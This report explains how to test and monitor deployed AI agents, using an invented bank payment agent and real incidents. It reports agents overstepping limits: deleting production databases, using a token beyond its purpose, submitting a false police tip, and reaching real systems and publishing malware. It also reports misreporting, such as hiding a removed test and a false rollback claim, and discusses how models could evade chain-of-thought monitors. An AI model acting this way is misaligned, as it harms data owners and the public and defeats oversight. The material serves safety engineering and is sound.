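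That figure applies only to failures like the planted ones, so the bank also needs people to check a random sample of the transfers the monitor did not flag. If clerks check 1,000 and the monitor has been missing a mistake that affects one transfer in 200, their chance of finding at least one example is above 99%.

The same sample provides very little information about rare failures. Finding no mistakes in 1,000 unflagged transfers shows, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% are wrong, which could still mean up to 60 missed failures a day. Suppose the agent fails once in 100,000 transfers and the monitor misses a fifth of those failures. Only about one unflagged transfer in 500,000 would then be wrong, and confirming a rate that low would take 1.5 million checks without finding a mistake, or 75 days of traffic.

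Complaints can partly solve this problem. If suppliers reported 20 wrong payments and the monitor had already flagged 16 of them, the estimated detection rate would again be 80%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The estimate would also be too high if the mistakes suppliers notice are the ones that are easiest for the monitor to detect.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. The monitor is 99.992% accurate, but if the car met only four dangers, the monitor missed half of them. They recommend defining in advance what counts as a correct decision and applying that rule independently of the monitor's own score. When the monitor has intervened, the assessor must also work out what would have happened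 without the intervention, as in the emergency braking study.

Developers use several of these checks together. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only failures that somebody noticed. Independent testing matters too. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the company's monitoring.

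### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the hypothetical agent fails once in 100,000 transfers, and its monitor catches 80% of failures and flags 0.1% of correct transfers. On an average day, the clerks will receive

20,000 × 0.001 = 20 false alarms

20,000 × 0.00001 × 0.8 = 0.16 real alarms

More than 99% of the alarms are false. The clerks will see a real one about every six days, after about 125 false ones. The monitor will flag about 58 of the 73 wrong transfers the agent will make in a year and miss about 15. If the agent improved to meet the bank's target of one wrong transfer a year, the clerks would still get 7,300 false alarms and would probably find at most one real failure.

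Checking 20 alarms a day at 15 minutes each would take five hours, which is a manageable workload for a bank. The greater danger is that a clerk who has just dismissed 125 false alarms will dismiss the real one too. The bank should therefore let some planted failures reach the clerks, so that the measured detection rate covers the clerks as well as the software.

False alarms are a problem even when misbehaviour is not rare. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) in agents' logs, but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. The models also caught 71–81% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), though all of the sandbagging cases were synthetic.

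A second reviewer can reduce false alarms. OpenAI's internal system has several layers, from probes that read a model's internal signals, through a reviewing model and an investigating agent, to human responders. Suppose the bank added a slower reviewer that dismissed 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones. The clerks would get about one alarm a day, and roughly one in eight would be real. But the whole system would catch 72% of failures instead of 80% and miss about 20 a year.

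Careful review can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR still had doubts about whether its AI reviewers had described them correctly. A payment is much easier to check than a transcript of that length, so the bank could check every transfer with rules and use the expensive reviewer only for the few that look odd.

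### What a delay costs

The hypothetical agent makes about 833 transfers an hour, so a six-hour delay between a failure and somebody stopping the agent lets 5,000 further transfers through. How many of those are wrong depends on the fault. Suppose a supplier of account data changes its format, and the agent starts misreading 5% of requests:

| Delay before the agent stops | Further transfers | Wrong transfers among them |
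|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14 | About 1 |
| 30 minutes | 417 | 21 |
| 6 hours | 5,000 | 250 |
| 30 days (waiting for complaints) | 600,000 | 30,000 |

When a fault repeats, a faster monitor prevents a great deal of harm. It can't prevent the loss from an isolated mistake if it checks the record only after the transfer is final. If a bank's payment agent makes 73 isolated failures a year and such a monitor catches 80% of them, the bank still loses all 73 payments, so the agent is not as safe as one that fails 15 times a year. To prevent those losses, the bank needs a gate that checks each payment before it is sent.

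The bank has to measure the delay between a wrong transfer and when the agent stops, including the time an alarm waits for a clerk. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. If the bank's agent worked in eight-hour sessions under a similar monitor, a mistake made in the first minute could go unreviewed for eight and a half hours, while the agent could make about 7,000 more transfers. Planted failures can also measure this delay, if the bank places some at night and at weekends and reports the longest delays as well as the average.

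### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a system's work or performance after release. The bank can look for it in the agent's inputs, its outputs or its failure rate.

Inputs are the easiest to monitor, because the bank can do it without knowing whether any payment was correct. If scanned invoices rise from 2% of requests to 10%, the agent is doing more work of a kind that its tests barely covered. But a change in inputs, such as a rush of bonus payments in December, may be harmless, and the agent can get worse while its inputs stay the same, for example after a model update.

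The bank can also monitor the agent's outputs without knowing the correct answers. It might track the average payment amount, the share of payments to new accounts and the share of requests the agent passes to a clerk. The bank would notice almost at once if the agent confused pounds with pence, but not if it occasionally picked the wrong one of two familiar suppliers.

Failure rates measure what the bank cares about, but somebody has to establish which transfers were wrong. The clerks' review of alarms helps with this. The raw count of alarms includes about 20 false ones a day and varies by chance, so the bank might set its limit at 35 to keep false alerts to about one a year. The agent's failure rate would have to rise about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 1,000, before the average day reached that limit. If the clerks confirm which alarms are real, the bank can set a much lower limit,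 such as three confirmed failures in a day, which would occur by chance about once in four and a half years. If the failure rate rose tenfold, the bank would reach this lower limit after about five days on average, by which time the agent would have made about nine wrong transfers.

### An alarm based on confidence bounds

A fixed daily limit ignores evidence that builds up slowly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a method that uses all the evidence so far and still limits false alarms. Before release, the tester grades a sample of the system's work and calculates an upper bound, U₀, on its normal failure rate. The tester also chooses a tolerance, ε, for how much worse the system may become. After release, the tester grades new cases as they arrive and keeps a lower bound, L, on the average failure rate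 since release. The alarm goes off when

L > U₀ + ε

The tester raises an alarm when the lower bound on the new rate exceeds the upper bound on the normal rate plus the tolerance. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, the same kind of sequential interval used for canaries, so the tester can check it after every case. If the bound on the normal rate has a 5% chance of being wrong and the confidence sequence has a 20% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 25%.

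The choice of bound matters greatly when failures are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed failure rate, where n is the number of cases and δ is the permitted chance of error. After 100,000 test transfers without a failure, it gives the bank an upper bound of 0.39%, or 77 wrong transfers a day. The zero-failure rule gives 0.003% from the same data. With Hoeffding's bound, the agent's failure rate could rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 without setting off the alarm.

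Grading enough cases is the other difficulty. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human grades with many from a model. Suppose a model grader marks 3% of a large batch as wrong. On a smaller batch that people have also checked, it marks 3.5% as wrong while the people find 2.5%. The grader is one percentage point too harsh, so the corrected estimate is

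3% + (2.5% − 3.5%) = 2%

On average this gives the right answer however bad the grader is, and a better grader makes the estimate more precise.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a small language model answering questions. Each step had one human-graded answer and 15 that only a model graded. From step 200 onwards, they added questions chosen to be too hard for the language model. Its true average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, or about step 450 with the strongest grader they tried, compared with about step 530 using human grades alone. These gains are useful, but even the earliest alarm came about 170 steps late, with settings that allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm.

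Methods that use no human grades avoid the cost of grading but need other assumptions. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes one such method. Zhang and colleagues object that these methods assume the deployed model's confidence is well calibrated, which is hard to verify. In their image-recognition test, a method of this kind raised no alarm in the period studied, while their own raised one 160 steps after the limit was passed.

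The correction would not help the hypothetical bank much in measuring its rarest failures, because the grader's false positives would still far outnumber them. With 1,000 human checks and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance variation in the correction would be about a hundred times larger than a failure rate of one in 100,000.

A long good record can also hide a new problem, because the alarm tracks the average failure rate since release. Suppose the agent fails once in 100,000 transfers for 300 days, then starts failing ten times as often, and the bank's limit is twice the original rate. The true average won't pass that limit for another 38 days, during which the agent will make about 75 wrong transfers, and proving the change will take longer.

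The bank can avoid this by starting a new test every day and raising an alarm when any test does. A false alarm will then occur eventually, so the guarantee has to be about the average wait for one. If each test has at most a chance δ of ever raising a false alarm, that wait is at least 1/δ periods. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses this kind of guarantee for monthly checks of loan-risk models, where a δ of 5% means an average wait of at least 20 months. For the bank's daily checks, the same δ would guarantee only 20 days. To guarantee 20 months, the bank would have to set δ at about 0.17% and accept slower detection.

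### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Many monitors for language-model agents read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, which can reveal information missing from its output. In one session from Zhang's coding-agent study, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then gave the user a summary with a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted". A monitor that read only the summary could easily have accepted it.

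A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works only while the model writes down the reasoning that matters. If developers reward a model for innocent-looking reasoning during training, it may learn to leave out the incriminating part and misbehave anyway. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two other warning signs, which are how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes there. Stronger base models and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase the second. Based on these imperfect measures, the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

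A detection rate measured on one model may therefore overstate detection on its successor. The bank could run the same planted failures through the monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without it. If detection fell from 80% to 50%, the approver would know that 30 percentage points depended on readable reasoning. The reasoning may add little to the detection of unintentional errors. An agent that misreads an account number will usually write a confident explanation of why it is paying that account, so comparing the payment with the invoice is a better check.

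The evidence so far is discouraging for using a model's internal signals to stop actions in advance. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi report negative results for all three methods they tested across three families of models. The bank could still use a signal that the agent is in a risky situation to decide which payments to check first, but the signal would not show that the agent was about to send a payment to the wrong account.

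### Difficulties in practice

NIST's official account of these problems is Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It collects their views and does not measure how often monitoring fails, but several of the difficulties would apply directly to the invented bank:

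- **Correct answers arrive late or never.** The bank may not learn that a payment was wrong until a supplier complains.
- **There are no agreed baselines or thresholds.** If nobody knows how often the clerks misdirect payments, nobody can say when the agent has become worse than they were.
- **Logs are scattered.** The model's supplier may hold the agent's reasoning, while the bank holds the payment records and a separate office handles complaints. The bank would need one reference number that follows each transfer through all three.
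- **Human review doesn't keep up.** If the bank doubled the agent's work, the false alarms would double too.
- **Models may behave differently when someone is watching.** This is the production version of evaluation awareness.

Workshop participants also complained that it is often unclear what should happen when a monitor detects a problem. The hypothetical bank makes more than 800 transfers an hour through the night, so it would have to decide before release who can halt the agent during those hours and whether that person needs permission.

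## Irreversible actions and the checks placed before them

Stopping the agent prevents the next wrong transfer but doesn't bring back the last one. When an action is reversible, the cost of a failure depends on how often somebody manages to undo it. If people undo a share r of failures at a repair cost of C, and each of the rest loses the full amount L, the average cost of a failure is

r × C + (1 − r) × L

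Suppose a typical misdirected payment is £10,000. A bank that spent £50 of a clerk's time trying to recall each one, and succeeded 95% of the time, would lose an average of about £550 per failure. The invented bank can't recall any, so it loses £10,000, about 18 times as much. To keep its yearly losses as low as the other bank's, its agent would have to fail one-eighteenth as often. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that lower failure rate takes about 18 times as many clean cases.

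Even in a canary release, the first failure costs someone money, and detecting it late can't recover the loss. More of the evidence therefore has to be gathered before release, and more of the protection has to act before each payment is sent.

### Four incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live production database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand.

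A sandbox test could have revealed this failure. Testers would give the agent a copy of a database, declare a freeze, run ordinary tasks a few hundred times and count any changes to the copy. Read-only access to the production database would have stopped the deletion even if the agent attempted it. Replit's fixes included automatically separating development and production databases and improving rollback. The agent was also wrong about recovery, which is a reason to rehearse a restoration before release instead of relying on an agent's output about whether an action can be undone.

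The next deletion happened on 24 April 2026 and took nine seconds. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. An agent running in the coding tool Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a practice environment at PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token (a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The command deleted the volume, which held the production database, along with the volume's backups.

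Railway later recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the disruption lasted about 30 hours. But on the Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Recovering data days later doesn't make its deletion reversible for someone who needs it that morning.

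To test for this, engineers could give an agent a task it can't finish with its own login, leave a working token in a nearby file and see whether the agent uses it. Crane writes that Railway's chief executive replied, "We have evals for this." In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes such tests for the company's agent, but a different agent deleted the volume. The command would have failed if the token had been limited to managing web addresses, which is what Crane had created it for. Crane says Railway offered no such limits, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

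The third case happened during a test in July 2026, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description". The page contained no description, as Brinsa's *Safe, as They See It* (2026) points out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

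Anthropic's Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip, which a spam filter caught before any detective saw it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the delay. Running the same tasks on copies of websites would have shown how often the model submitted forms. Software that let the model read pages but blocked every submission would have stopped the tip, even if no one had foreseen that the model might fill in a police form. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. If that monitoring acts only after a submission, it will shorten the delay but won't prevent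 another false tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, treats it as much less severe than earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during four cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the worst case, Brinsa reports, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a company's live database.

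Another of the four incidents occurred in January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it and that the company found it only in August. The most useful test would have been one of the environment, such as trying to open an outside web page from inside it. A firewall that blocked all outgoing connections would have stopped all four incidents.

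These failures may not have been rare once the agent was in the wrong situation. Brinsa describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. When Anthropic replayed the transcript, the model started the attack 83% of the time. At that rate, testing the situation twice would have had a 97% chance of revealing the behaviour, so the hard part was thinking of the situation to test.

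### Making the action reversible

Engineers need less evidence about an agent when its actions can be undone. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion sent by software took effect at once. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the same delay would have saved the database. Railway now applies it to every deletion and also delays deleting backups. Abdelwahab notes elsewhere that a simple undo button requires a good deal of engineering. Railway runs the processes behind such features on software that keeps a full history of each process and can pause it.

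A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. Forty-eight hours is long enough to notice a deleted database, but not a misdirected payment that a supplier reports a month later. Backups protect against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's login can't delete them.

The invented bank can't reverse a transfer once it is sent, but the agent could write each payment into a queue for ordinary software to send an hour later. A monitor that raised an alarm within that hour could then stop the payment instead of only recording the loss. Most customers would accept the delay when paying an invoice, but some would not when buying a house.

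### Limiting size and rate

A cap on payment size limits what an error can cost, though it doesn't make the agent more accurate. Even after a month of shadow deployment with no errors, the agent could still make about 36 wrong transfers a year. If the hypothetical bank lets its agent pay at most £5,000 at a time and sends larger payments to clerks, 36 mistakes can cost at most £180,000. Without the cap, a single mistake could cost more than that. The cap is also easy to verify, because a few lines of ordinary code enforce it and engineers can test that code with payments above and below the limit.

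Rate limits deal with faults that repeat. Suppose 1% of the bank's payments normally go to accounts it has never paid before, or about eight an hour. A change in data format then makes the agent send 5% of all payments to unfamiliar accounts by mistake. Software that stops the agent at the 25th new account in any hour would do so after about 30 minutes and 21 wrong payments. A normal hour would almost never include 25 new accounts.

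The bank has to apply its caps to totals as well as to single payments, because an agent that can't send £20,000 may send £5,000 four times. This concern is realistic because most of the behaviours in Anthropic's October report were forms of what the company calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Asking a person to confirm

Replit's agent had an instruction to show its changes first, but nothing enforced it. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a personal assistant in which ordinary code enforces confirmation. The code assumes a tool can change something unless it is labeled read-only. When the model calls a tool without that label, the code holds the call and shows it to the user for approval. Approval lasts ten minutes and covers only that exact call, so the model can't use approval for one action to carry out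 another.

Enforced confirmation still depends on the person paying attention. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users to approve its commands. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

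Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

| Who decided | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| An automated check | 937 (89%) |

The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

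The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also makes the automated check, so it had a commercial reason to want the check to do better. But the gap is very large, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious, whereas a subtly wrong account number would be harder to spot.

Frequent confirmation would be a poor safeguard for the invented bank. If each approval took one minute, clerks would spend 333 hours a day approving 20,000 transfers, and they would say yes to nearly all of them. The bank could instead ask about only 20 payments a day, such as large payments to new accounts, and have the clerk look up the account number independently rather than click a button. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single commands. This may be partly because plans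 need changing more often, but it is consistent with people taking more care over fewer, larger decisions.

### What automated gates miss

The automated check in that experiment is a language model that reviews each of the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Several tests have measured how many dangerous actions it misses. gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's early results, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test that used tasks such as cleaning up files and restarting services.

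| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of the agent overstepping its task | 52 | 17% |
| Risky actions in the stress test | 142 | 81% |

The tests used different versions of the gate and different definitions of danger, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the measured miss rate clearly depends on which errors the testers choose. The real cases are the most relevant to an approver and among the hardest to collect. With only 52 of them, the true miss rate behind the measured 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Anthropic warns against treating a 7% miss rate on another set of invented attacks as the rate on real traffic, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

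A gate's designer must also trade missed errors against false alarms. In the early results, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of real actions and missed 1.8% of the invented leaks. Adding a second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 5.7%. At those false-alarm rates, the hypothetical bank would hold up 1,700 correct payments a day with one stage and 80 with two. Most users of a coding agent would choose two stages to get fewer false alarms, but a bank whose payments are final might use only the first and pay extra staff to review the held payments, so that it misses fewer errors.

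What happens after the gate blocks an action also matters. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Manual approval did much worse in Anthropic's experiment, and this rule brings it back just when the agent keeps attempting actions the gate flags as dangerous. The bank could stop the agent at that point instead.

### The arithmetic of a gate

A wrong transfer now needs two failures. The agent has to make an error, and the gate has to miss it:

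rate of wrong transfers = agent's error rate × gate's miss rate

The invented bank's target is one wrong transfer in 7.3 million. If the gate misses one error in 1,000, the agent can make up to one error in 7,300 transfers and still meet that target. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the agent meets this limit takes about 22,000 failure-free cases, compared with 22 million without the gate. The bank receives 22,000 requests in little more than a day, although it should spread the test cases over more days to cover different conditions.

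The bank also has to show that the gate misses at most one error in 1,000, which requires testing it on about 3,000 errors without a miss. Together the two tests support the full claim at 95% confidence, because if the combined rate is above the target, at least one of the two rates must be above its own limit, and a rate above its limit has at most a 5% chance of passing its test.

The bank can divide the work differently:

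| Gate's permitted miss rate | Agent's permitted error rate | Clean cases for the agent | Errors the gate must catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 730,000 | 2.2 million | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 73,000 | 219,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 7,300 | 22,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 730 | 2,200 | 30,000 |

A gate that missed 17% of errors would fall near the top of the table, and the agent would then need about 3.7 million clean cases.

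The saving disappears if the bank waits for the agent to make the 3,000 errors by itself. At one error in 7,300 transfers, that would take about 22 million transfers (3,000 × 7,300), or the original three years. The same is true of every other row. If the agent's error rate is a and the gate's miss rate is m, the gate's test needs 3/m errors, and each takes 1/a transfers to appear. The total is 3/(a × m) transfers, the same number the bank would have needed without a gate, and for a given m it rises as the agent becomes more accurate.

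So the bank has to deliberately plant, or seed, errors. Software can generate 3,000 of them in minutes by changing account numbers, amounts and payees, but 3,000 variations on ten mistakes provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent tests. Some seeded errors must also reach the clerks who decide whether to release held payments. An agent at its limit makes 1,000 errors a year, so if clerks wrongly released one in 100 of those the gate had stopped, the bank would lose about ten more payments a year.

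### When the agent and the gate fail together

The multiplication is exact only if the miss rate is the rate for the agent's own errors. Seeded errors can be easier to catch. For example, changing a digit in an account number creates a mismatch between the payment and its invoice, which almost any gate will catch. The agent's real errors are more likely to come from confusing or forged invoices, and the gate may miss these errors for the same reason the agent made them.

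Suppose the gate misses one in 1,000 ordinary errors but always misses a share c of the agent's real errors, because whatever misled the agent also misleads the gate. Its true miss rate is

c + (1 − c) × 0.001

For an agent that makes 1,000 errors a year, even a small share matters:

| Errors that always mislead both | Wrong transfers a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |

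The gate could catch all 3,000 seeded errors in every row, provided that none of them was of the shared kind.

Anthropic's tester study provides rough evidence on whether two very different checks fail independently. The testers blocked 137 (14.6%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 it missed. If they had blocked the same share of those 116 as of the whole set, they would have caught about 16. Some dangerous commands were apparently hard for both to recognize. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

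In the PocketOS deletion, safeguards that looked separate could fail for the same reason. Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and the company's own project rules both failed. Both were text that the same model was supposed to follow, so one bad decision by the model could violate both. The backups were on the same volume as the database, so one command could delete them together.

The hypothetical bank can reduce the failures shared by the agent and the gate if the gate uses different information and a different method. A second copy of the agent's model reading the same invoice will probably make many of the same mistakes. A short program that compares the account number with a supplier record confirmed by telephone won't misread the invoice, because it doesn't read invoices. The program will still approve a payment to the wrong supplier if that supplier's account is also confirmed,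 so the bank needs a separate miss rate for each kind of error and a different check for payments to the wrong supplier.

The bank should also test the gate on mistakes the agent has made itself. In a month of shadow deployment, an agent at its limit would make about 82 errors. If the gate caught only 70 of them after catching all 3,000 seeded errors, the bank would know that the seeded errors were too easy. Catching all 82 would be reassuring, but the miss rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, which again allows for about 36 wrong transfers a year. The bank could collect more of the agent's own mistakes by running it offline on unusually difficult requests, though the mix would differ from that in real traffic.

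A gate works only if every route to the action passes through it. Railway's 48-hour delay did not protect PocketOS because the agent used a route without it. Brinsa argues that approval should therefore cover a specific combination of model, permitted actions and controls, and that an approver should reopen it when any of these changes. If somebody at the bank left a second payment login where the agent could find it, the agent could send money without passing the gate, and its permitted error rate would fall back from one in 7,300 to one in 7.3 million.

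## What current certification rules and release practices require

The invented bank set its own limit of one wrong transfer a year. In some industries, a regulator or standards body sets such limits. Aviation authorities set them for aircraft systems, and the international standard IEC 61508 sets them for electronic safety equipment in places such as chemical plants. Rules that cover AI products mostly let the developer choose the number. These rules include UL 4600, a voluntary standard for self-driving vehicles; the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules for medical devices; and the EU AI Act, which covers many industries. The laboratories that build the most capable language models largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release.

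| Regime | Numerical failure limit | Do tests have to demonstrate it? | Rare, severe outcomes | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | Yes, down to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Only in part; engineers mostly calculate it | Limits tighten with severity, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe | The applicant assesses the modification |
| Aircraft software (the standard DO-178C) | No | No limit to demonstrate; tests check the requirements | Worse possible effects call for a stricter development process | The developer analyses the change and repeats the affected work |
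| IEC 61508 | Yes, for each safety function | Not for the software | Functions that prevent greater harm get stricter levels | The developer analyses the change and repeats the affected work |
| UL 4600 | The developer chooses | The developer argues the case with mixed evidence | The developer must identify hazards and justify the remaining risk | The developer updates the argument |
| FDA | No general limit | Tests depend on the device | The manufacturer analyses probability and severity | Changes in an approved plan need no new application |
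| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The developer chooses | Yes, against the developer's thresholds | The remaining risk must be acceptable | A substantial modification needs a new assessment |
| Frontier laboratories | None common to the industry | No | Developers write their own risk assessments | The developer decides when to assess again |

### Where aviation's numbers apply

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains its limits for failure conditions in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft and the people in it.

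| Class | Worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly lower safety margins, or some discomfort | 10⁻³ (for reference only) |
| Major | Much lower safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The strictest figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, was derived from a target accident rate for all of an aircraft's systems combined. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the objective was to get below one. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, dividing that target equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

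Engineers check this by estimating how often each part fails and calculating how often the dangerous combinations will occur, rather than by flying an aircraft for three billion hours. They must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and design the aircraft so that the failure isn't catastrophic. An equivalent rule for data would have prohibited the design at PocketOS, where one command deleted a database together with its backups.

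The FAA's treatment of hidden failures is also useful for anyone who relies on a gate. A backup can stop working without anybody noticing until the main part fails. One acceptable safeguard is to keep the backup's failure rate, multiplied by the time a failure can stay hidden, to no more than 1/1,000. If the main part then fails once in a million hours, the probability of losing both is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

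The hypothetical bank's gate could also fail without anyone noticing. If this happened once every 1,000 days on average, staff would have to test the gate every day to stay within the same limit. Even with daily tests, a broken gate could let through up to one of the 1,000 errors that the agent may make each year under the bank's plan, which would use up the whole allowance of wrong transfers.

The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload the crew, the applicant may assume in its analysis that the crew responds correctly, but should check this with pilots and other specialists, and sometimes in a simulator. It would be dangerous to assume the same of clerks who approve payments, given that Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

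The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the numerical requirement because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. It instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. This approach may be a better precedent for AI agents than the 10⁻⁹ requirement, because an approver can require a delay or a payment cap without knowing how often the agent will fail.

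### Whether aviation proves that software can meet a number

Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that aviation proves "verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds are structurally possible for highly complex systems". They cite the limit of 10⁻⁹ for critical functions such as flight control, and DO-178, the standard for developing aircraft software (now DO-178C). They report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard.

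Aviation shows that an authority can set numerical limits and make engineers design around them, but not that anyone can verify a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for software. The FAA acknowledges in its guidance that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is evidence that the developers worked in a way that prevents and catches mistakes.

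DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect of a failure. At the top level, the developer must meet 71 objectives, which include tracing each requirement to the code and the tests, and showing that the tests exercise every condition that affects a decision in the program. The standard states that developing software to a given level does not establish a failure rate for it. Even for whole systems, the FAA describes its failure-rate figures as guidelines, and a design that meets them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

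The safety record can't show that the software meets the limit either. Suppose a type of aircraft made 62 million flights, averaging two hours each, without a catastrophic software failure. The zero-failure rule would then give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still 24 times the limit.

The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, so the crashes need not count as failures of certified software. Checking code against its requirements can't protect passengers from a dangerous requirement unless somebody recognises the danger.

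Development assurance is also hard to apply to a language model. In ordinary software, an engineer can point to the line of code that compares two account numbers, but training spreads a model's behaviour across billions of parameters that no one wrote individually. Levy and Perl describe attempts to prove properties of neural networks mathematically instead, including those of a network used to avoid aircraft collisions. An exact method for counting failures took hours on networks of 300 neurons and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger ones.

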